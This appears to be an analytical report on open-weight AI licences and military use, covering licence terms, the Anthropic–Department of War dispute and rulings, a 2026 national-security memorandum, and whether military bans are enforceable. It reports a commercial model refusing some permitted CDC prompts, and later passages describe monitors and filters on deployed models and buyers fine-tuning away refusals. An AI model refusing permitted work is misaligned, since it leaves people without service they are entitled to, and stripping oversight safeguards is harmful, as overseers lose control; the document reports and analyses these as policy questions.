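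In February 2025, at the AI summit in Paris, Mistral announced a partnership with Helsing, a German company that develops AI software for fighter aircraft and makes attack drones. The two planned to build vision-language-action models for defence. These models take in images and instructions and produce actions for a machine to carry out. Mistral did not need to amend a policy or grant a public exception before announcing the deal, because it could agree different terms with Helsing from those that applied to ordinary customers of its hosted services. Klyman had anticipated that developers might negotiate custom contracts with weapons manufacturers.

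Mistral's agreement with the French armed forces followed within a year. The armed forces ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees it. Mistral had very little to explain compared with Meta, which had to justify welcoming a use it had previously banned.

The Nvidia Open Model License, introduced in June 2024 with the Nemotron-4 model, allowed commercial use and did not ban military use. However, it automatically ended users' rights if they disabled a safety guardrail without replacing it with a similar one suited to their purpose. That could matter to a defence team that wants a model to discuss explosives, which safety training often prevents. The team would have needed to show that its replacement was good enough. Nvidia's move to the permissive OpenMDW licence removes this problem for models released under it. Nvidia had no ban to lift when it reached its agreement with the Pentagon in May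 2026.

Alibaba released its early Qwen models under its own Tongyi Qianwen licence, which restricted who could use them and for what, but for commercial reasons. Companies with more than 100 million users needed permission, and nobody could use the models' outputs to improve a competing model. Klyman accordingly lists Qwen-VL, a Qwen model that handles images, as having no acceptable-use policy. With Qwen2, in June 2024, Alibaba moved most of the family to Apache 2.0. This changed little for armies, because neither licence mentions them.

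Developers that never banned military use have not had to explain why, so less is known about their motives. A licence without use restrictions is the simplest choice for a company that wants as many people as possible to build on its model. Klyman suggests that one reason developers go without usage policies is that a corporate client's cautious lawyers may otherwise recommend a model that has none.

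### MiniMax kept its ban

MiniMax, a Shanghai company, has taken the opposite approach to DeepSeek. In the list of prohibited uses that came with the licence for two January 2025 models, MiniMax-Text-01 and MiniMax-VL-01, it told users not to "Assist with, engage in or in any way associate with any military purpose." Taken literally, the ban on any association would stop a museum from using the model to write captions for an exhibition about the navy.

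MiniMax released M1, a reasoning model, in June 2025 under Apache 2.0, without the ban. But the ban appears again in the model licence for M2.5, dated 13 February, where MiniMax (2026) changed "in any way associate with" to "otherwise support". This slightly narrower wording probably doesn't cover the museum, but it probably does cover a company that writes payroll software for a navy.

The licence for M2.7 caused a dispute, mostly about its commercial terms. MiniMax (2026) allows free non-commercial use and prohibits commercial use without prior written authorisation. An appendix lists five prohibited uses, and the second is to "Assist with, engage in or otherwise support any military purpose." The two restrictions apply separately. An army that runs the model on its own computers and sells nothing is arguably a non-commercial user, so the commercial terms might not stop it, but the appendix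 would still prohibit military use. A defence contractor would be subject to both restrictions, and the email address MiniMax provides is for requests about commercial use.

The M2.7 licence also has a drafting gap. The M2.5 licence explicitly incorporates the list of prohibited uses into the agreement, but the M2.7 licence grants permission subject to five numbered conditions, none of which mentions the appendix containing the list. The appendix begins "You agree you will not use", and MiniMax clearly intended it to bind users, but a lawyer for somebody accused of breaking it could point to the omission.

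Developers complained at length on the Hugging Face page where MiniMax published the model. One wrote that the licence had been much more reasonable six hours before the release. Another objected that the military clause conflicts with the GPL, a common free software licence that does not allow anyone to add restrictions on what recipients do with the code, so a volunteer could not use M2.7 to fix a bug in most free software projects. This stretches the clause, because the M2.7 licence restricts use of the model and has no term about the code the model writes. But armies use free software, and the phrase "otherwise support" is vague enough to worry a careful volunteer.

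Ryan Lee of MiniMax replied in the same discussion that the new commercial terms were meant to deal with companies that had hosted MiniMax's models badly, for example by compressing them too far. Users had blamed MiniMax for the results. Lee also said that some people at MiniMax had opposed releasing the weights at all, that the licence was the best outcome available, and that calling it a "modified MIT" licence had been a mistake. He invited people to name clauses that blocked legitimate uses, but gave no reason for the military clause.

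One possible reason is that a Chinese company with customers abroad has an interest in showing American officials that it forbids military use, because Washington has penalised many Chinese firms over links to the Chinese armed forces. But DeepSeek had the same interest and dropped its ban, so this explanation is weak by itself.

For its next model, M3, MiniMax loosened the terms that had caused the complaints. Companies whose products based on the model earn up to $20 million a year now only have to send a notice, while those earning more need authorisation. MiniMax kept the ban on military purposes word for word. It has now done so through at least two rewrites of the licence in 2026, so the ban looks deliberate rather than left over from an old template.

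### The rules side by side

IntuitionLabs' *Open Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026) counted at least eight major vendors of open-weight language models in September 2026 and found that no two model families had identical licensing. Their terms on military use differ less than this suggests. The table gives the terms for a recent model from each developer, with OpenAI's hosted models for contrast. "None" means that the terms do not mention military use.

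| Model | Licence or terms | Words on military use | Developer's defence work | Last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hosted models | Service agreement and usage policies | Bans weapons work; national-security use needs approval | Classified work for the US Department of War, agreed February 2026 | November 2026: approval rule extended to law enforcement |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 and a one-line usage policy | None | As above, with hosted models | August 2025: first release |
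| Google Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | None | Pentagon contract, July 2025; Gemini for Pentagon staff | April 2026: Apache 2.0 replaced Google's own terms |
| Mistral Large 3 | Apache 2.0 | None | French armed forces; Helsing | December 2025: Apache 2.0 replaced the research licence of Large 2 |
| Nvidia Nemotron | OpenMDW for newer models | None | Pentagon agreement, May 2026 | OpenMDW replaced Nvidia's own licence |
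| DeepSeek V4 | MIT | None | None announced | January to March 2025: MIT replaced a licence with a military ban |
| Alibaba Qwen | Apache 2.0 for most models | None | None announced | June 2024: Apache 2.0 replaced Alibaba's own licence for most models |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax Community License | Bans assisting or supporting "any military purpose" | None announced | 2026: looser commercial terms, same ban |

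The developers in the table have four kinds of history. OpenAI and Google each rewrote a policy. DeepSeek replaced a licence that banned military use with one that could not include such a ban. Mistral, Nvidia and Alibaba had no ban in their main licences to begin with. Granting exceptions is mainly Meta's approach, though OpenAI's rule also allows them with approval. MiniMax fits none of these groups so far.

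### What two surveys found in 2024

Two papers tried to count what usage policies prohibited before several of these changes. Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers as they stood on 18 April 2024, 12 of which published the weights of their main models. Going through the policies line by line, Klyman listed 127 distinct prohibited uses and recorded which developers prohibited each one. Klyman credited a developer with prohibiting a category of use only if its policy's wording was nearly identical to the category's.

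Only seven of the 30 policies explicitly prohibited weapons-related content, while 26 prohibited disinformation. The seven came from Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Stability AI and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle. Four of these developers published weights, so a third of the open developers and a sixth of the closed ones had such a ban. The Allen Institute also singled out "military surveillance".

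Open developers prohibited 24.5 uses on average, against 20 for closed developers. The spread within each group was large (standard deviations of 13.5 and 15.1), so the gap of 4.5 doesn't mean much. Klyman offers some explanations for it. Many open developers copy a standard licence that contains a long list of prohibited uses. The sample left out open developers with no policy, which raises the open average. Open developers also often can't enforce their rules against individual users, so adding another rule creates little extra work for them.

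Neumann and Jones (2024), in *PRISM*, came to the opposite conclusion from the same data. Using Klyman's dataset but their own classification of companies as open or closed, they compared the average number of prohibitions in each category of harm. Closed developers had more in most categories, for example 5.23 against 4.46 for malicious and illegal activities and 3.41 against 2.69 for misinformation and deception. Neumann and Jones concluded that open developers tend to be less restrictive, and suggested that this is partly because such rules are so hard to enforce after release. The other paper uses the same difficulty to explain why open developers have more rules.

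*PRISM* and Klyman may disagree partly because they sorted the companies differently. The averages in *PRISM* fit a split of 13 open developers and 17 closed ones, while Klyman had 12 and 18. With groups this small, moving one company can shift an average noticeably. Most of the differences between categories in *PRISM* are small, and *PRISM* doesn't test whether they could be due to chance.

Neumann and Jones found that open developers had an average of 2.23 prohibitions on sensitive and high-risk applications, compared with 1.11 for closed developers. This is the largest relative gap they report, and it goes against their paper's conclusion. The category is the closest one to military use and includes many national-security threats, but it also covers other uses, so the averages are not counts of military bans.

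Neither survey is a good guide to the rules that bound people who downloaded a model, because Klyman checked a developer's terms of service first and looked at the licence of its main model only if those terms had no usable policy. DeepSeek's entry therefore comes from its terms of service and omits the military ban that had been in its licence for six months. Mistral's entry counts 38 prohibitions that applied to its hosted service but not to the Mixtral weights. *PRISM* reused Klyman's data, including both entries.

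Much of what the surveys recorded has since changed. OpenAI, which Klyman classed as closed, has since released open weights with almost no restrictions. DeepSeek has dropped the military-use ban from its licence, and Meta has released a model without one. Four of the seven companies and institutes that prohibited weapons content have defence agreements: Amazon, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. MiniMax, which now has the plainest ban of these developers, was not in the sample.

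Klyman worried in 2024 that a developer might publish a model without restrictions but privately impose them on commercial customers, leading regulators and the public to think its use was unrestricted. With military use, the reverse has been the more common problem. Meta and OpenAI published restrictions, then privately agreed with particular customers that some would not apply.

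## What do defence buyers demand, and why do open weights suit them?

In 2026, the US Department of War set out to buy only models that came without developers' rules on their use, rather than negotiate exceptions to those rules. It wants to use models for anything the law allows, prevent suppliers from switching them off, and have several suppliers to choose from. Open weights under a permissive licence meet the first two demands without negotiation, but the department then has to do work that a supplier would otherwise do.

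### The "any lawful use" clause

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, wrote in an AI strategy sent to senior leaders on 9 January that his department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

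Such a clause lets the buyer use a model for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's own policy forbids it. According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy*, an AI system would have to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general, not a higher standard of "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. Hegseth did not explicitly drop the department's long-standing preference for human control, and Defense One thought commanders might disagree about how much of it still applied.

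An "any lawful use" clause binds whoever signs the contract, which for an open-weight model is often a contractor rather than the developer. A contractor that accepts the clause for a tool built on Llama is promising uses that Meta's public licence forbids, so it needs to know that Meta's exemption for US agencies covers all lawful uses. Nick Clegg's blog post doesn't make clear whether it does. A contractor that builds on a model under Apache 2.0 or OpenMDW can sign without asking the developer for permission.

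Two of Hegseth's other instructions favour open weights, but a third tends to favour closed models. He told program managers to buy systems whose parts outside companies can replace without the main contractor's help, which is easier when the model is a file that any competent firm can install. He also banned models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers, and a buyer that holds the weights can retrain a model whose tuning it dislikes. But he made the department's ability to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release a primary criterion for future purchases. That favours the company with the strongest model, which usually doesn't release its weights.

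### The two limits Anthropic would not drop

Anthropic, which develops the closed model Claude, was the supplier that refused the clause. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the dispute in her August *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, through other companies' platforms.

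The usage policy for this work was looser than Anthropic's public one and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the department had accepted those limits. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

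In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept those two.

Anthropic gave different reasons for its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It objected to existing law as the standard for surveillance, arguing that the law was not written to address what AI makes possible and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On autonomous weapons, it argued that Claude could not yet do the job reliably, which could change with a better model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted one without these limits.

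Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors, none of which would hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and the department's affiliates, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he thought would let him compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that using the act would imply the company was essential to national security, while the label would imply it was a danger to it.

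Anthropic did not accept. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth applied the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

The label comes from a law written for a different purpose. Congress was worried in 2010 that globalised manufacturing left military systems open to attack, so it let the secretary exclude a supplier where there was a risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national-security system or otherwise subvert it. The department's 2012 instructions describe the threat as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile elements.

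Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, justified applying it to Anthropic in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also complained that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained this complaint by saying that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Finally, he complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had told the department before it acted that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

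Michael's complaints, whatever their merits, all concern a supplier that stays involved after delivery. Users don't have to contact Nvidia before using Nemotron, and an Nvidia executive would be unlikely to learn which operation it was used in.

### Two rulings on one company

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The San Francisco case concerned the 2010 law, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The case in the federal appeals court in Washington challenged a label under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing (Anthropic, *Brief of Petitioner*, 2026, title page).

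Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on almost every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, that it had denied Anthropic a hearing it was owed, and that the designation did not fit the 2010 law. She relied heavily on how Claude works inside a classified system. Once Anthropic hands the model to the department or a main contractor, the company cannot access, alter or shut down the model or see what anyone types into it. The government offered no evidence against this. By the time of the ruling, it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and it argued instead that it had lost trust in the company.

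The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite decision on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, via Defense News, 2026), the majority thought it reasonable to designate a company that had refused to allow autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

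The judges seem to have had different failures in mind. Lin asked whether Anthropic could sabotage a deployed model, and the record showed that it couldn't. Katsas's phrase also fits a model that refuses an instruction because of its training, without anyone at the company intervening. Something similar had already happened at a civilian agency. In 2025 the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A promise not to alter the model would not have solved this, though the agency might have been able to solve it by retraining the model.

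On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Under the two current rulings, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors are unlawful, but the department can still keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the 2018 law.

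The courts disagree about whether the department can punish a company, but not about whether it can choose its suppliers. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI vendor, and Anthropic had offered to step aside. So the department can make "any lawful use" a condition of sale whichever ruling survives. A company that refuses may face more than a lost contract. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, one of Anthropic's main arguments for rehearing is that the ruling puts US companies at risk of punishment for turning down the department's demands. An American developer thinking of adding a military ban to its next open-weight licence has reason to follow the case.

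### OpenAI's agreement and the eight of 1 May

OpenAI announced its February deal for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic. It agreed to let its models be used for all lawful purposes but supplies them only through the cloud, behind its own safety filters. In an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei called the deal's safety layer "safety theater". Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

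Anthropic relied on firm prohibitions in its contract, but Lin found that it had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the department did with Claude. OpenAI accepted the department's wording and relied on filters that can, in principle, block a request. Outsiders cannot check whether those filters work as OpenAI describes, but if they do, OpenAI may have more influence in practice than Anthropic had, despite conceding more in its contract.

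OpenAI was also one of the eight companies, including SpaceX and Google, whose agreements for classified networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7 the department announced on 1 May. Level 6 is the standard for processing classified data in the cloud, and level 7 covers top-secret and other highly sensitive material, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. The department did not tell DefenseScoop which of the eight were already authorised to run on those networks.

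Michael told CNBC the same day that relying on any one partner had been "irresponsible", and that the department now had "multiple different paths with open source and proprietary". He described open source as a new effort for the department. Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* reports that about a week later he told a conference that the military would "never again" depend on a single model, and that the eight had agreed to "all lawful use cases".

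He also explained that Anthropic had been hard to replace because connecting a model to classified systems takes so much work that he could not simply turn on another one. This somewhat weakens the case for open weights. A buyer can download an open model for free without negotiating, but engineers still have to connect it to the same protected systems, and the department wanted several models in place before it needed them. Rand Waldron, who runs Oracle's cloud business with governments, told reporters that the department was looking to replace Anthropic "with four model providers".

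Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI are the open-weight developers in this effort. Nvidia's OpenMDW licence already lets the War Department use Nemotron for any purpose, so the department does not need an agreement to get permission. The agreement appears to provide help with installation, since the department wrote that the companies would "provide resources to deploy their capabilities" on the classified networks.

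The award to Reflection is harder to explain. In a letter to Hegseth on 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked why the department had chosen a company that had not yet publicly released any model, and what criteria it had used (Warren 2026). She also asked whether any official had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, or his representatives, though her question is not evidence that anyone did.

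A defence ministry can have ordinary reasons to sign with a start-up that has no public model. Few American companies develop large open-weight models, and an early agreement gives the ministry a place in the queue for the start-up's models and the start-up a customer. But under the January strategy, officials were to judge AI by measured use and mission impact, and a company without a public model has little evidence of either.

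### What Trump ordered in June

On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a memorandum Joe Biden issued in 2024. It covers the Department of War and extends the department's demands to the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national-security role. Three of its provisions are relevant to open weights.

Under the memorandum, agencies "shall adapt commercial or open-source AI technologies" from a range of suppliers. Where a commercial product doesn't suit the mission or its security needs, they may deploy customised models, including ones they have customised themselves, or build their own. The memorandum treats open-source and commercial models equally and does not define "open-source". An official could read the term to include a downloadable model with use restrictions, but a model whose licence restricts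 military use would still conflict with Hegseth's January instruction.

Agencies must make sure, in their contracts or in some other way, that neither a company nor an adversary is able to block an AI system that personnel depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. Because the test is capability, a supplier that could switch a system off fails even if it has no intention of doing so.

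Anthropic's limits might have complied with the memorandum, because they were promises by the customer and Lin found that the company had no power to stop a use that broke them. OpenAI's arrangement is harder to reconcile with it, because a filter on OpenAI's cloud service can prevent use. Whether the arrangement complies depends largely on whether the phrase about knowledge and approval applies to the whole list or only to modification. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, the former official Nguyen describes the provision in a way that applies the phrase to disabling and degrading too. On that reading, OpenAI's filters are acceptable, since the government agreed to them. On the narrower reading, an agency would struggle to rely on any model that the developer hosts. Weights on the government's own machines comply under either reading.

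Agency heads must, as far as the law permits, end their dealings with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with these policies, and the order extends to subcontractors. Agencies may terminate contracts for default, which treats the company as having failed to perform, or for convenience, which doesn't require alleging fault. They can grant exceptions for up to a year, for instance for urgent operations or testing, but each agency head must personally report them to the White House in writing within 30 days.

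The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that this part is aimed at companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. That is surely the intention, since the memorandum came three months after the break with Anthropic. The text is less direct. It refers back to the memorandum's general policies on supplier control, reliability and civil liberties, and does not contain the phrase "any lawful use". A supplier threatened with termination over a purely contractual limit would therefore have an argument against it, although a classified annex, due within 90 days, may address this.

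A developer that only publishes weights has no contract for an agency to terminate. The provision applies to the companies that sell systems built on those weights, which gives them another reason to prefer a model whose licence does not mention military use.

### What the buyer gets from holding the weights

A closed model installed on a customer's own system can be about as hard for the developer to switch off as a downloaded open-weight model. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't withdraw Claude Gov after delivering it. The copy in the classified system kept working during the company's dispute with the government, which gave itself six months to replace it. This complicates the usual argument for open weights, that no supplier can take them away.

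After a closed model is installed, its supplier can still decline to provide the next version or to renew the agreement, leaving the customer with an ageing model and perhaps no right to keep using it. With weights published under a permissive licence, the right to use that version does not depend on a continuing relationship, and the department can take the file to a different contractor. Claude, by contrast, reached the department's classified work through a partnership with Palantir, a defence software company, so the department depended on both Anthropic and Palantir being willing to supply it.

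Defence buyers also want to run models on air-gapped systems. Closed models do run on classified networks, but the developer decides where, and OpenAI has decided against devices in the field. A drone unit or submarine crew can install gpt-oss or Nemotron on any hardware that can run it, subject to its own commanders' rules. France wanted Mistral's models on French infrastructure for much the same reason.

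Fine-tuning is probably the largest advantage of open weights. Michael's memo and Katsas's opinion both dwell on models that behave in ways the military didn't choose. A closed developer can customise a model for a government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, but the customer has to explain what it wants and wait. An agency that holds the weights can fine-tune the model itself, as EdgeRunner's developers did with gpt-oss-20b, but on its own classified records, which the supplier never sees. It can also train away refusals that get in its way. Permissive licences don't require the agency to publish the modified model, so it can keep it secret.

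A defence buyer can also share an open model it has customised with other parts of government. Trump ordered the defence and intelligence agencies to start exchanges of AI data and models, open to users on several separate secure networks, and told agencies to make customised models available to one another where possible. With a closed model, each transfer may need the supplier's consent or another licence fee. With Nemotron, the navy can fine-tune a version for maintenance records and give it to the air force the same day, if security officers agree.

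Lastly, a buyer using open weights need not worry about the developer's opinions. The government's remaining argument against Anthropic in the San Francisco case was that it no longer trusted a company that criticised it in the press. If Nvidia denounced the secretary of war, a copy of Nemotron already on a classified server would be no less trustworthy.

Michael worried that Claude might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Having the weights does not remove this worry, because reading them does not reveal how the model will respond to an unusual input. The buyer still has to test the model or trust whoever trained it. This is one reason a permissive licence alone doesn't make a model acceptable to the department, which says it wants suppliers from the "American technology stack".

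### What the buyer takes on

The first cost is testing, though the department already did a good deal of it. Before it approved each new Claude model, its own staff and cloud companies tested the model's security and compared its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests, but it answered questions, acted on feedback and trained a replacement model when something was wrong. Someone who downloads a model gets none of this unless they pay for it. That explains the agreements with Nvidia and Reflection better than any need for permission does.

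The buyer also loses the developer's knowledge of how the model fails. In a January email to Michael, Amodei wrote that Anthropic based its proposed limits on its understanding of Claude's capabilities, edge cases and failure modes, and that it was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations. A buyer could disagree with the limits and still want the warning. If a targeting cell fine-tunes a downloaded model, the developer doesn't know that the new version exists. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so the developer's published test results may no longer describe it.

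In his memorandum, Trump told the department and the intelligence chiefs to submit standard methods for testing and validating AI within 120 days, by early October, along with a joint strategy for managing its risks. He also asked for a test range and a plan for more secure computing centres. An agency that hosts its own models needs the computers as well as the tests, whereas a customer of a hosted service pays for them through its bill.

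The January strategy makes thorough testing harder. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, and created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That judgement is defensible for software that drafts memos, but much harder to defend for a system that suggests targets. With open weights, there is also no supplier to slow deployment if the department misjudges the risks.

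Maintenance may be the largest cost over time. A downloaded model's file doesn't change, so the model neither degrades nor improves. Lin noted that even Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. Similarly, an agency that has fine-tuned an open model must repeat the fine-tuning, test the result and reconnect everything that depended on the old version each time it adopts a better model from the developer. Hegseth's 30-day target applies to the newest models, so the more an agency customises, the harder the target will be to meet.

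An agency that downloads a model is also responsible for the safeguards around it. It starts with whatever refusals survive its own fine-tuning and has to build the rest. Claude's commercial version has monitors that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had a lighter monitor that scored the risk of each prompt but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Trump's memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so agencies that choose open weights have accepted a duty to build monitors of this kind themselves.

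### Who should set the limits?

The case for leaving limits to the law starts with accountability. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case. AFPI quotes its lawyer Joel Thayer, who accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business but objects to an unelected company becoming embedded in military systems and reserving "a private veto over lawful operations". Amodei conceded part of this before the break, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

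Thayer's argument is stronger against the kind of limit Michael described, where an officer has to call a company for permission during an operation, than against a limit both sides agreed to in advance. Governments often accept conditions on what they buy, and the department had bought Claude on these same terms.

Warren objected to the standard itself, arguing that allowing all lawful use "leaves the door wide open" to violations of civil liberties and harm to civilians because the law has important gaps. The department buys large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal information, and no law prohibits it from using lethal autonomous weapons. A clause allowing all lawful use therefore permits much that many people assume is illegal.

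The requirement that commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" with autonomous weapons is in a department directive, which the department can rewrite. Trump ordered a rewrite within 90 days. OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons applies where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If that means policy as amended, a looser directive would loosen OpenAI's limit too, but if it means policy as it stood in February, the limit would stay the same. Warren asked for the full text of all eight agreements, and whether OpenAI's terms in May were the same as in February. She also asked whether any of the eight companies got narrower language that the department had not offered to Anthropic, and gave Hegseth until 20 July to reply.

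Others doubt the executive will police itself. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), called the June memorandum's assurances on constitutional rights and privacy "lip service". Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon under Biden, found more continuity with Biden's policy than the rhetoric suggests, but thought that a system of human accountability only works if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, noted that the memorandum leaves open who decides what counts as lawful, and thinks Congress should write the limits into law.

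Nguyen's answer seems the best of these, and it is the only one that open weights don't undermine, because a statute binds the department whether it rents Claude or downloads Nemotron. A supplier's limit binds the department only if there is a supplier to insist on it. Anthropic could not technically enforce its two prohibitions, but they had a considerable effect because the department needed the company's signature and the company refused to give it. That refusal led the public, two courts and Congress to argue about autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department doesn't need anyone's signature to download a model under a permissive licence.

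## Can a ban on military use be enforced in law once the weights are public?

A developer could probably enforce a military ban against a company that clicked to accept it, but not against most armies. Many people who have a popular model got their copy from a source that didn't ask them to agree to any terms. Whether the ban binds them depends mainly on whether copyright covers weights, which no court has settled.

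No AI developer seems to have sued over a breached use restriction. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) found that developers had suspended some accounts but had never asked a court for damages or an order to stop. They had good test cases, since people have used Stable Diffusion, a family of downloadable image models, to make sexual images of others without their consent, and its licences prohibit harassment. In 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that made such images, but under California's business law rather than the licence. Chae and colleagues (2026) still relied on cases about ordinary software and websites to explain why usage policies may not bind anyone.

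Meta came closest to testing this in court in March 2023, after the weights of its first LLaMA model leaked. It sent copyright takedown notices to sites that carried copies. It gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the notices, so no judge ruled on its copyright claim.

### Does copyright cover weights?

A copyright licence is permission to do things, such as copying, that the law otherwise reserves to the owner. Copyright binds everyone, so if Meta holds copyright in Llama's weights, an arms maker that copies them without permission infringes it, even if it got the file from someone else. If Meta holds no copyright in them, the arms maker doesn't need permission, and Meta's terms bind it only if it agreed to them.

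The first of two main arguments against copyright in weights in the United States is that US law requires a human author. Since 2023, the Copyright Office has refused to register material whose expressive details a machine determined, and it compares a person who types a prompt to someone instructing a commissioned artist. Training a model is similar, because Meta's engineers chose the data and the training method but a program set the billions of weights. Chae and colleagues think weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright for this reason, though they note the lack of settled precedent.

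The other argument is that copyright protects expression, not systems, processes or methods of operation. McCabe (2026) argues in *Shadow Derivatives* that weights are functional and therefore fall outside the rules on derivative works, which give an owner control over adaptations. If so, a developer has no copyright claim over a fine-tuned version either.

A federal appeals court ruled in 1983, in a case Apple brought against a maker of compatible computers, that copyright covers programs in machine-readable form. A developer could cite this ruling in reply, since weights are also long strings of numbers that people copy whole. But a computer produced those programs from source code that a programmer wrote, and nobody wrote the weights in any comparable sense.

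A developer could also claim copyright in the weights based on its creative choices. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters is enough to make someone the author of the weights. It also considers whether weights are a compressed copy or a derivative of the training data. That theory would bring weights under copyright, but the rights would belong largely to the people whose books and pictures the developer trained on, so a developer facing lawsuits from them would be unwise to argue it.

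The argument that copyright does not protect model weights looks stronger than the argument that it does, at least in the United States, and scholars have raised similar doubts about EU and Canadian law. Copyright probably does cover the small amount of code that a developer ships with a model, since people wrote it, but this does little to help enforce a ban because users can run the weights with other software.

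### A condition or a promise

Even if a court found copyright in weights, the developer would have to show that military use falls outside the permission it gave, not just that it breaks a promise the user made. The leading American ruling on this distinction is the Federal Circuit's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a dispute over model-railroad software.

Robert Jacobsen managed a project that wrote DecoderPro, free software for programming the chips that control model trains. Matthew Katzer's company copied parts of DecoderPro into a competing program that it sold. The company left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any description of its changes, all of which DecoderPro's licence required. Katzer admitted the copying but said the licence allowed it.

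The trial judge thought DecoderPro's licence so broad that Katzer had at most broken a contract, and refused to order the company to stop. The appeals court overturned that decision. The licence described its terms as conditions and granted the right to copy "provided that" users met them, a phrase that usually creates a condition under California contract law. The court sent the dispute back to the trial judge on that basis, according to *Jacobsen v Katzer*, a case summary by the licensing organisation Creative Commons.

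The owner's remedies depend on whether a licence term is a condition or a covenant, meaning a mere promise. A user who ignores a condition has no permission and infringes copyright, so the owner can seek an injunction, a court order to stop. If the term is a covenant, the owner can usually sue only for breach of contract and has to prove a loss, which is difficult when it gave the model away.

Katzer also argued that Jacobsen had no economic interest to protect because the software was free. The judges disagreed because a free release can bring users, reputation and improvements from strangers. Stanford CIS (2008), a law-school centre that had argued on the side of Creative Commons in the case, concluded that owners can use copyright to enforce public licences that specifically list their conditions.

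Military bans are harder to enforce this way than the credit requirement in Jacobsen, partly because of how they are drafted. Llama users "agree" not to do certain things, which sounds like a promise rather than a condition, and MiniMax left its ban out of the numbered conditions in the M2.7 licence. The Civil Software Licenses are better drafted, providing the work "under the condition that" nobody builds it into weapons.

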